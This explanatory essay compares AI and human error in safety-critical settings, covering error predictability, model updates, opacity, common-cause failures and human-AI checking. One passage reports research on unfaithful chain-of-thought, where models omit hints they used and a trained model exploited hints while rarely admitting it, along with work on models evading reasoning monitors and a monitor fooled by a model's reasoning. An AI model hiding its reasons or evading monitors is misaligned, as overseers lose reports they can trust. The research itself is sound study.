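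The researchers used that small model to estimate how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight AI models. GPT-4 ranked first when scored for a user who relies on an AI whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, but last when scored for a user who needs to be 99% sure. In one example from the survey, people who saw Llama 2 work out an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do some basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong.

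GPT-4 scored lowest for the cautious user, but its mistakes were about as hard to foresee as those of Alpaca, a much weaker model that made more of them. Scores for this user ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca. They depend almost entirely on how much people doubted a model's wrong answers, and hardly at all on how many answers it got wrong. The scores imply that people would have had about 62% confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers and 61% in Alpaca's.

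Language models' mistakes might be predictable if they fell mostly on questions that people find hard. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on sums, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting text. The models made more mistakes on questions that people find hard, but they also failed on some very easy ones, so there was rarely a level of difficulty below which users could safely stop checking the answers. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions.

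More advanced models also tended to give a plausible wrong answer where earlier ones gave no usable answer. When participants checked the models' answers, they often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could see were hard. They did better on easy sums and on many anagrams, where answers are simple to verify.

These models are now several generations old, and none was a reasoning model. Zhou and colleagues also collected examples of easy questions that somewhat newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, got wrong, but these examples can't show how common such failures were.

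### Do AI mistakes differ in kind?

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that the main problem with AI mistakes is their "weirdness", more than their frequency or severity. They say human mistakes tend to cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and is likely to admit to not knowing calculus. People also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted. Language models make mistakes at seemingly random times and on any subject, so a model might be as likely to claim that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus problem wrong. Models also state wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

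If that is true, many existing safeguards will work less well for AI. Hospital staff count the instruments after an operation because they know that surgeons sometimes leave one inside the patient. Schneier and Sanders want new safeguards for the mistakes that AI makes, such as asking a model the same question in several slightly different ways and combining the answers. They concede that people share some of AI's odd behavior. Rewording a question, for example, can change the result of an opinion poll as well as a model's answer.

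AI models, even the older ones, made more mistakes on questions that people find hard, which is evidence against the claim that their mistakes are spread evenly. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the outcomes of scientific experiments and were more accurate on the questions that human experts rated as easier. The experts' ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did.

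Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave short everyday problems to 142 people and 46 language models. In one problem, a bowl of soup is on the table and someone turns on the stove. The soup gets colder, but both people and models often answered that it gets warmer. The types of problem that were hard for people were mostly also hard for a small model, Gemma 4 12B (the correlation was 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match). People can also be confidently wrong. A second group of participants, given the same questions again, tended to repeat their mistakes and even justified them.

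The answers of more capable models matched the pattern of human answers less closely. GPT-5.2 got 87% of the problems right and DeepSeek-R1 got 90%, compared with 71% for people. Workers who rely on their own sense of what is difficult may therefore be worse at foreseeing the failures of the most capable models, even though those models fail less often.

Other research suggests that stronger models make more human-like mistakes. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. Many people coloured the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. The AI models also tended to settle on rules that were too simple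 or explained only some of the examples.

The researchers then trained software to tell human errors from AI errors. Given one of each from the same puzzle, the software picked out the AI's error 68% to 77% of the time for AI systems less accurate than people. For systems more accurate than people, the rate was 57% to 63%, which was not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Studdiford and Lupyan compared which questions people and models got wrong, whereas LeGris and colleagues compared the wrong answers that people and models gave on puzzles both had failed. An AI could fail on surprising puzzles and still give the sort of wrong answer that a person might give. A worker would then find the mistake easier to recognise after seeing it, but would still not know when to expect one. LeGris and colleagues could also reproduce only about half of the wrong answers, whether from people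 or from the strongest AI, by making small changes to a correct solution, and the rest may include the strangest ones.

Schneier and Sanders's description may fit long tasks better than single questions. *The Hot Mess of AI* reports that the longer leading models reason and act, the larger the share of their error that comes from variation between attempts rather than from a consistent tendency. A worker would find it hard to learn which mistakes to expect from an AI that fails differently each time.

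### Using another model to predict the failures

A company can use a second model, instead of its workers' intuition, to predict when an AI will make mistakes. This model, called an *assessor*, is trained to estimate the chance that the AI will succeed in each case. *PredictaBoard* (2025) tests AI models and assessors in pairs, so that developers can compare models on predictability as well as accuracy.

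Average scores are little help in predicting how an AI will do in individual cases. One version of DeepSeek-R1 got 90.5% of the questions right on one mathematics test and 13.3% on another, although both were meant to measure mathematical reasoning. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tried to explain such differences. They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science each question requires, and its ratings agreed closely with those of human raters. For each of 15 language models, the researchers then trained an assessor to predict from these ratings which questions the model would get right.

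The assessors' discrimination, or how well their scores separated successes from failures, averaged about 0.84 on questions similar to those used in training, 0.81 on new types of task and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Using a model's average accuracy as the prediction for every question would score 0.5, because it can't separate successes from failures. The assessors were also well calibrated, with average errors of 1 to 4 percentage points.

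To see what these figures might mean for the chemical plant, suppose that its AI would fail on 50 of 10,000 alarms. The company uses an assessor to pick out the riskiest tenth or so and sends them to the automatic shutdown, which fails 1 time in 100. If the assessor's scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, the results are roughly as follows:

| Assessor's discrimination | AI failures sent to the shutdown | Total failures, including the shutdown's own |
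|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 55 |
| 0.75 | 19 | 42 |
| 0.84 | 27 | 33 |

As before, choosing the alarms at random makes the plant less safe. Even the best assessor in the table misses 23 of the AI's 50 failures. The company should probably plan on a value closer to 0.75 than 0.84, since real emergencies are likely to differ from the alarms used in training. An accurate AI also gives an assessor few failures to learn from. If the AI fails on 1 alarm in 200, a test of 3,000 alarms will produce only about 15 failures.

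Developers can also look for warning signs inside the AI. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes simple statistical models that use a language model's internal activity, before it starts to answer, to predict whether it will solve a mathematics or coding problem. The difficulty encoded in that activity differed systematically from human judgements, so this method might reveal risks that a worker would miss. Asking the model whether it will succeed is easier but less dependable. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model it tested was overconfident, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they could solve.

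### When an update changes the mistakes

Workers who have learned where an AI fails can miss new mistakes after the developer updates it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will need to return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may make the wrong decision for some of them.

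Bansal and colleagues used an online game to test whether people can foresee an AI's mistakes. Players checked objects for defects with the help of an AI that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting the AI's verdict when it was correct and lost 16 cents when it was wrong. They could also ask for a guaranteed answer, which earned nothing. To make money, they had to learn which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

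Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85% for some players. Their scores improved if the update only removed old mistakes. If it also introduced new ones, they did worse than players whose AI had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

The researchers also measured the *compatibility* of updates, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained models to predict outcomes such as deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new versions were more accurate, but their compatibility ranged from 76% to 40%. At 40%, the new version gets wrong 60% of the cases the old one got right. Most real updates are probably less drastic than going from 200 examples to 5,000.

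Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty for new mistakes during training:

total penalty = ordinary penalty for errors + *λ* × penalty for new errors

A larger *λ* makes the new version more compatible with the old one. Bansal and colleagues found that developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but that high compatibility could greatly reduce accuracy. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (*Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, 2020) improved this trade-off by about 20% on average, and far more for some users, by tailoring the update to each user.

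Staff changes can cause similar problems, but when a trainee replaces an experienced worker, everyone in the control room can see that someone new is at the panel. An updated AI may look the same as the old one. Suppose the old version fails on 50 of 10,000 alarms, mostly when two sensors disagree, and the workers know this and catch 45 of the failures. The new version fails on only 30, but in situations where the workers have learned to trust the AI, so they catch just 10. Uncaught failures rise from 5 to 20. To prevent this, the company could run both versions on the same test alarms and show the workers which ones only the new version gets wrong.

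## Whether an AI model is more opaque than a human mind

Workers who know which alarms an AI gets wrong may still not know why. *Opacity* is the difficulty of finding out why a person or a model made a particular decision. A neural network, the kind of model behind most modern AI, turns its input into an answer using millions or billions of numbers set during training. Engineers can read all of these numbers and still not know why the model left a valve shut. If a shift worker leaves the valve shut, the company can ask them why.

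### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people's explanations of their decisions reveal less than they seem to. A judge who refuses bail can give reasons, but these don't describe the mental process behind the decision, which may have depended on a hunch or a first impression. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says in the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* that people recognise a handwritten number without being able to explain how.

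In 2018, a committee of Britain's House of Lords called it unacceptable to use AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless the AI could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee also wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in safety-critical uses, even if it was less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues object that such rules could keep out accurate systems for not meeting a standard of transparency that human decision-makers wouldn't meet either.

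Zerilli and colleagues oppose only the demand that explanations describe an AI's inner workings, not explanations in general. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three levels at which we can explain behaviour: the physical level of atoms and forces, the design level of parts and their functions, and the intentional level of beliefs and goals. We normally explain people at the intentional level, for example by saying that a worker opened the valve because they believed the vessel was overheating. Zerilli and colleagues think that similar explanations should be enough for AI. For example, the plant's engineers might learn that the AI left the valve shut mainly because one sensor read 70°C, and that it would have opened the valve at 90°C.

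### How well people know their own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) contains the classic evidence that people misreport their reasons. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

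Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which didn't help anyone solve the problem, but they all credited the twirling weight and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

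Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often explain their behaviour by choosing a plausible cause, much as an outside observer would. Such explanations can be correct when the real cause is obvious. They say they designed their own studies around situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the results don't measure how often people are wrong in general. Other psychologists later criticised some of their statistics.

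In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues caught people explaining choices they had never made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason, but in three of the 15 cases used sleight of hand to hand over the other one. Participants noticed 13% of the switches at the time, or no more than about 26% counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Some participants had only two seconds to choose, according to Lumen Learning's *Pitfalls to Problem Solving*, but even those with unlimited time missed most of the switches.

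The British Psychological Society reports that explanations for switched photographs were about as detailed, emotional and confident as those for unswitched ones. Johansson (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, compared the wording of the two sets and found very few differences. Futility Closet's *Choice Blindness* (2021) reports that 84% of participants said in interviews that they would have noticed such a switch.

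A trained worker may have better access to the reasons for a decision about a reactor than people have to their reasons for a trivial choice between two strangers' faces. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can usefully report what they are thinking while they work on a problem, even if they are poor at reconstructing it later. An investigator would therefore learn more from a recording of what the crew said during the emergency than from an interview the next day.

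The British Psychological Society describes research arguing that we also "delude ourselves" into thinking we understand human decision-makers, and that holding more accurate algorithms to stricter standards than people may therefore do harm.

### Reasons for a stricter standard

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, accept that human minds are opaque but defend a stricter standard of transparency for algorithms. Their main example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. The aircraft's software relied on a single sensor, which wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, so the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. At Dennett's intentional level, it is accurate to say that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it, but engineers could prevent another crash only by knowing that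 the design depended on one sensor.

According to Günther and Kasirzadeh, engineers can often obtain design explanations for algorithms but not for brains. Engineers also choose an algorithm's design, so they bear more responsibility for what it does.

But the Lion Air software was a conventional program whose rules engineers could read. A complete list of a neural network's parts and numbers would satisfy the demand for design information without revealing why the network failed. Günther and Kasirzadeh recognise part of this problem. They note that an image model's decision might depend on an arithmetic combination of pixels that people have no word for, in which case an explanation in terms of beliefs would be made up. They suggest explaining the decision at the design level instead, but that helps only if someone can understand the design.

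Zerilli and colleagues also understate what we ask of people. They write that human decision-makers have never had to give anything like a design-level explanation, but accident investigators look for that kind of explanation. They consider causes such as fatigue, poor training and confusing displays, which a pilot might never give as reasons for an error. Looking for causes beyond an AI's stated reasons in safety-critical work would therefore apply the same practice to machines.

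Another argument for a stricter standard is that people share a psychology, so a worker can imagine why a colleague misread an alarm. The moon-landing experiment partly supports this, because students predicted a human operator's results better than an AI's. But this familiarity helps more with typical errors than with unusual ones, and it can make a false explanation convincing.

People can also be held to their reasons. A worker who tells colleagues "I always open the valve when two sensors agree" has some incentive to do so next time, because the colleagues will notice if they don't. Stating a reason can change a person's behaviour even when the reason was false. In a later experiment by Johansson's group, people who had accepted a switched photograph as their own choice tended to choose that face when they saw the same pair again.

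An AI's explanation of one alarm has no such effect on the next, unless the company keeps it in the model's instructions or uses it in training. But the company can test the AI on thousands of alarms to check whether it follows a stated rule, while checking a worker's promise that thoroughly would take years.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should care more about whether an AI works than about whether anyone can explain it. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out his argument before replying to it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. London calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models "a lethal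 prejudice", because it exposes patients to avoidable mistakes.

A plausible explanation can mislead doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that less drastic surgery worked as well.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that more accurate diagnoses don't necessarily improve patients' health. Drug trials usually measure what happens to patients, whereas tests of an AI often measure only whether its answers are right. Its effect on patients also depends on whether doctors use it and how they interpret its output. One pathologist told researchers that an AI "doesn't have to be very accurate" if it is used only to point out suspicious areas for a person to examine. Hatherley and colleagues also question whether more interpretable models must be less accurate.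 Researchers could address their first point by testing doctors and AI together and measuring patients' health, which is consistent with London's emphasis on trials.

A well-known pneumonia case is harder to reconcile with London's view. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe a neural network that predicted pneumonia deaths more accurately than simpler models did. In the records, patients with asthma had died less often than others because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, so the network learned that asthma meant low risk. A hospital that used its predictions to decide who could go home might have discharged some of the patients who most needed treatment. Those predictions would have looked accurate in a test on past records. Researchers spotted the problem because a simpler model, trained on the same records, had learned the same pattern as a readable rule. A trial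 with real patients might also have exposed it, but possibly only after some had died.

### Would you choose the opaque surgeon?

In 2020, Hinton asked people on Twitter to suppose they had cancer and had to choose between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but can't explain how it works, and a human surgeon who cures 80% and can explain. He asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal.

With no other information, a patient should choose the AI. The example also exaggerates the human surgeon's advantage in explaining, since a surgeon can say why they chose an operation but not exactly how they judge by touch where a tumour ends. But it leaves out where the 90% came from and which patients make up the other 10%. Suppose that the AI does well with a common type of tumour and badly with a rare one:

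| | Common tumour | Rare tumour | All patients, if 10% have the rare tumour | All patients, if 40% have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI surgeon | 95% | 45% | 90% | 75% |
| Human surgeon | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A patient with the rare tumour should choose the human, despite the AI's higher average. If 10% of patients had the rare tumour, a hospital that sent only those patients to the human surgeon would cure 93.5% of all its patients. In a hospital where 40% of patients had it, the AI would cure fewer patients overall than the human.

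The hospital can discover this weakness without an explanation from the AI by breaking down the results by type of tumour, but someone has to think of doing so. If the weakness depended on something nobody had recorded, such as the brand of scanner, the hospital might need to find out what the AI was responding to.

### What models leave out of their explanations

Engineers often explain an image model's decision with a second program, which might highlight the parts of a scan that most influenced the result. These *post-hoc explanations* only approximate what the model did. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* warns against requiring them. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that an approximation can still help doctors understand how a system behaves and work more accurately with it.

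Language models can explain their answers, but their explanations have some of the same faults as people's. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The researchers also rewarded a model in training for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to choose them more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings its reasoning mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases.

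Written reasoning is more informative when a model can't solve the problem without it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, found that models struggled to hide their intentions in such tasks without substantial help. This resembles Ericsson and Simon's view of people who think aloud. But persuasive reasoning can also mislead. In the 2026 incident described earlier, Anthropic's monitor flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning.

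Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with what happened inside it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal signals estimated the size of the answer while another determined its last digit, and together they produced 95. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school. Like Nisbett and Wilson's participants, it gave a plausible account of how someone might have done it.

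*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports Anthropic's version of the switched-photograph experiment. Researchers inserted an unrelated word into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually replied that the word was a mistake. If the researchers also planted the idea of the word in the model's earlier internal activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it sometimes made up a reason for using it. In another test, the best model detected a planted idea only about 20% of the time. Models therefore seem to have some access to their own internal activity, but not enough for an engineer to rely on.

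### Looking inside the model

*Interpretability* is the study of what a model's internal activity represents and how it leads to an answer. Researchers can test an interpretation by changing that activity. When the Anthropic team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found signals representing Texas. They then ran an experiment that nobody can run on a worker's brain, replacing these with signals for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

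However, the team's method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each short prompt could take hours to analyse. Finding one mechanism also doesn't rule out others. Engineers might identify the signals that lead the plant's AI to open the valve on one alarm, but different signals might determine its response to the next.

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that it would focus on more practical safety work.

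Engineers can learn a lot without understanding a model's internal activity, because they can copy the model and run it again. Suppose the plant's AI leaves the valve shut and the vessel bursts, after two sensors had disagreed and a software update had changed the time stamp format. The engineers replay the same readings 1,000 times, and the AI leaves the valve shut 970 times. It still leaves the valve shut 965 times when they make the sensors agree, but only 12 times when they restore the old time stamp format. The new format is clearly the main trigger, although the engineers still don't know why it matters or which other formats would have the same effect.

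Investigators can't return a worker to the moment before an accident. They can interview the worker, who now knows how the emergency ended, or run other crews through the same emergency in a simulator. Those crews may behave differently, as the Halden crews did.

These advantages depend on keeping the exact model, its settings and a full record of the readings. A company that rents a model over the internet may have no access to its internal numbers, and the developer may have withdrawn that version by the time investigators need it. Such a company might find it easier to investigate one of its own workers than the model.

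### When a track record is enough

The company can rely on the AI's track record when future alarms resemble past ones and neither the AI nor the plant has changed. The record also has to be long enough for the risk involved, and the company must be able to recognise failures. An AI that reads the same gauges thousands of times a day, with an independent shutdown system as backup, could meet these conditions, and the company would then gain little from knowing how it reads them.

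Opacity matters more when conditions change. If the company starts making a different chemical, the old test results don't show whether the AI had learned to recognise a runaway reaction or only the temperature pattern typical of the old product. Engineers who knew which it had learned could judge how many of those results still applied. Otherwise they would have to treat many of them as irrelevant and test the AI again.

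After a failure, an explanation that is plausible but false could lead engineers to fix the wrong thing. The company might retrain a worker who blamed a lapse of attention when the real problem was a badly placed display. It might also rewrite an AI's instructions because the AI cited their wording, when the cause was something else. It is safer to test the stated reason before acting on it, which is usually easier with the AI.

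Courts may want to know how a decision came about, but a worker who disagrees with the AI during an alarm mainly needs to know which of them is right. Hatherley and colleagues point out that highlighting part of a scan gives a doctor who disagrees with the diagnosis little reason to accept it. A reason the worker can check is more useful. If the AI recommends opening the valve and reports that the sensor showing a normal temperature hasn't changed by even a tenth of a degree in 40 minutes, the worker can check the readings. The observation is useful even if it played no part in the AI's recommendation.

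## Failures shared by many machines or many people

When a company installs the same AI in all its plants, every plant is prone to the same mistakes. Human workers make mistakes too, but mostly different ones at different times. An AI and a human operator with equal failure rates can therefore pose different risks when a company uses many of each.

If 1,000 human drivers each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of misjudging a junction on any given day, an average of one driver does so each day. If their errors are independent, the chance of ten or more on a given day is about 1 in 9 million. A fleet of 1,000 driverless cars running the same program might handle every junction correctly except on one day in 1,000, when unusual conditions across the city make every car fail. The fleet also averages one failure a day, but all 1,000 failures happen on the same day.

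The two fleets have the same number of failures in the long run, but 1,000 failures at once can do more harm than 1,000 spread over time, because a city has only enough ambulances and tow trucks for an ordinary day's accidents. However, engineers are far more likely to notice 1,000 identical failures at once and trace them to their cause.

Real fleets fall between these extremes. Cars with the same software don't all meet the same conditions, and ice can make many human drivers skid on the same morning.

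### Common causes and the beta factor

A *common-cause failure* happens when several supposedly separate parts fail together for one reason, such as a flood or a maintenance mistake repeated on each part. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* explains that these failures can defeat redundancy, the practice of installing spare parts so that the system keeps working if one breaks. NRC guidance tells analysts to look for groups of parts that share a purpose, manufacturer, maintenance routine or environment.

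The simplest way to estimate the effect is the *beta-factor model*. It divides each part's failures into those that affect it alone and those that come from a shared cause, and *β* is the shared fraction. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* notes the assumption that a shared cause disables every part in the group. If each of two parts fails with probability *Q* when needed, then

P(both fail) = *βQ* + ((1 − *β*)*Q*)²

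Suppose the chemical plant has two identical automatic shutdowns that each fail 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, both will fail 1 time in 10,000. If a tenth of each shutdown's failures have a shared cause, the probability that both fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 925, which is about 11 times higher. Adding a third identical shutdown would improve this only to about 1 in 1,000, because the shared cause would disable all three. The company would do better to remove that cause, perhaps by giving the second shutdown a different type of sensor.

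When two copies of one AI model read the same data, *β* is close to 1 for errors of judgement. A second copy protects the plant if the first copy's computer breaks down, but it is likely to misread the same alarms as the first.

An AI and a simple shutdown system can also fail from the same cause. In the earlier example, the plant could meet its target with an AI that failed 1 time in 10, as long as the AI and the shutdown system failed independently. If both rely on one temperature sensor that sticks at a normal reading in 1 emergency out of 500, the vessel will burst at least that often, even if the AI makes no mistakes of its own. That is twice the acceptable rate.

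### When one person's error makes another's more likely

Companies often have a second person check the first. If each fails 1 time in 100, it is tempting to conclude that both will fail 1 time in 10,000. THERP, the method from which SPAR-H derives, warns against this and provides five levels of dependence. If *N* is the second person's ordinary chance of error, the formulas give the chance of a second error once the first has happened:

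| Dependence | Chance of a second error | With *N* = 0.01 | Chance that both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 0.060 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 0.151 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 0.505 | 0.0051 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The formula for high dependence works as though the second person repeats the first person's error half the time and judges independently the other half. The check then removes only about half of the first person's errors, instead of 99%. The same formulas apply when one person does two related steps, such as reading one gauge and then the next.

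Analysts choose the level of dependence by judgement, which adds to the disagreement between their estimates. Some researchers, including Yang and Park in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, are trying to base the equations on measurements.

Shared training is one source of dependence between failures. It led all four crews in the American simulator study to fail the same task, so replacing one crew with another would not have helped. Shared procedures have a similar effect, since two workers who follow the same faulty instruction will both turn the wrong valve.

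Hierarchy can also stop a check from working when the second person has noticed the problem. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM flight engineer asked whether another Boeing 747 was still on the runway. The captain said it wasn't, nobody in the cockpit objected again, and the take-off continued. The aircraft collided, killing 583 people.

### Different programs with the same faults

Letting separately written programs vote on each output works best if the programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. Each program had to pass an acceptance test.

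Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million inputs. The programs were individually reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Up to eight programs failed on the same input. Some programmers, even at different universities, had made equivalent mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

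The result shows that engineers can't calculate how often two programs will fail together by multiplying their individual failure rates. Separate versions can still be useful, because two programs that fail together ten times as often as expected may still be much more reliable as a pair than either is alone.

Language models from different companies may have even more in common, because developers train them on much of the same text and sometimes on one another's outputs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models made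 highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This is a problem for a company that wants one AI to check another, because upgrading both could lower each model's error rate but make the remaining errors harder for the checker to catch.

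The models in these studies are now old. The 60% figure also applies only to questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often a second model would catch the first one's mistakes. At the chemical plant, where the only choice is whether to open the valve, two models that are wrong about the same alarm will always give the same wrong answer. The company would need to measure how often both models get the same alarm wrong.

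### Pairing a person with an AI

A person and an AI might make a better pair than two people or two models, because they differ more. Radpour (2026) argues this in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, in response to a test of AI models' knowledge of laboratory safety. The test's developers had concluded that models that identify less than 70% of hazards are unsafe to use. Radpour objects that the relevant measure is how many hazards the person and the AI both miss.

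If a researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%, and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. The AI would catch 70% of the hazards the researcher misses, even though it misses more hazards overall. Radpour also considers a tired researcher on a night shift who misses half of all hazards. The same AI would reduce the share that goes unnoticed to 15%.

These figures depend on independence. If *a* and *b* are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between misses, then

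P(both miss) = *ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

| Correlation | Hazards that both miss | Reduction from the researcher's 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 14 points |
| 0.2 | 9.7% | 10.3 points |
| 0.5 | 15.2% | 4.8 points |
| 0.76 (the maximum for these rates) | 20% | none |

At the maximum, the AI notices nothing that the researcher misses. If the two specialised in different hazards, the correlation would be negative and together they could miss fewer than 6%, or even none.

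Radpour assumes that human and AI errors are "largely uncorrelated" as long as the AI only advises or checks. People miss hazards because they are tired, distracted or used to cutting corners, and an AI doesn't have those problems. This is plausible for lapses of attention, but some hazards are hard for both people and AI to spot, such as a build-up of static electricity that nobody has recorded. Suppose half of all hazards are easy to spot and half are hard. The researcher misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, while the AI misses 10% and 50%. Overall, the researcher still misses 20% and the AI 30%. Even if their misses are independent within each group, together they miss 9% of all hazards, instead of the 6% expected if their misses were independent overall.

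Studdiford and Lupyan's comparison of people with a small language model supports this concern. More capable models matched people less closely. A strong model may therefore be a better partner because it makes fewer mistakes and because its mistakes differ more from a person's.

Radpour calls for tests of how often people and AI jointly detect hazards, how correlated their errors are, and how willing people are to act on the AI's warnings, but provides no new measurements. The chemical company could collect them by giving workers and the AI the same simulated alarms separately, then counting how many both got wrong. It should also test workers and the AI together, because relying on the AI can make the worker's check less independent. If the researcher in Radpour's example acts on only half of the AI's correct warnings, the pair will fail on 13% of hazards, even if their errors are uncorrelated.

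The benefit also requires that either partner can prevent the accident. This condition was not met in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, when a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past.

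The car had correctly stopped, but the assistant's mistake caused it to move again. If Waymo had required the car's decision to match the assistant's before the car moved, it might have stayed where it was, though this rule would also cause more unnecessary delays. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo did.

### Waymo's cars in a power cut

The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 shows that a cautious rule can cause trouble when every car follows it at once. Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to California regulators that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had few problems in the first hours. At around 5 p.m., the cars' requests for remote staff to confirm that a dark junction was safe rose far above normal, and Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m.

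The cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more in situations that regulators count as needing outside help. Waymo notes that some of these stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. That is just under 4% of the stops, which is consistent with Waymo's figure. The authority also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted each stop as a separate car.

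At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

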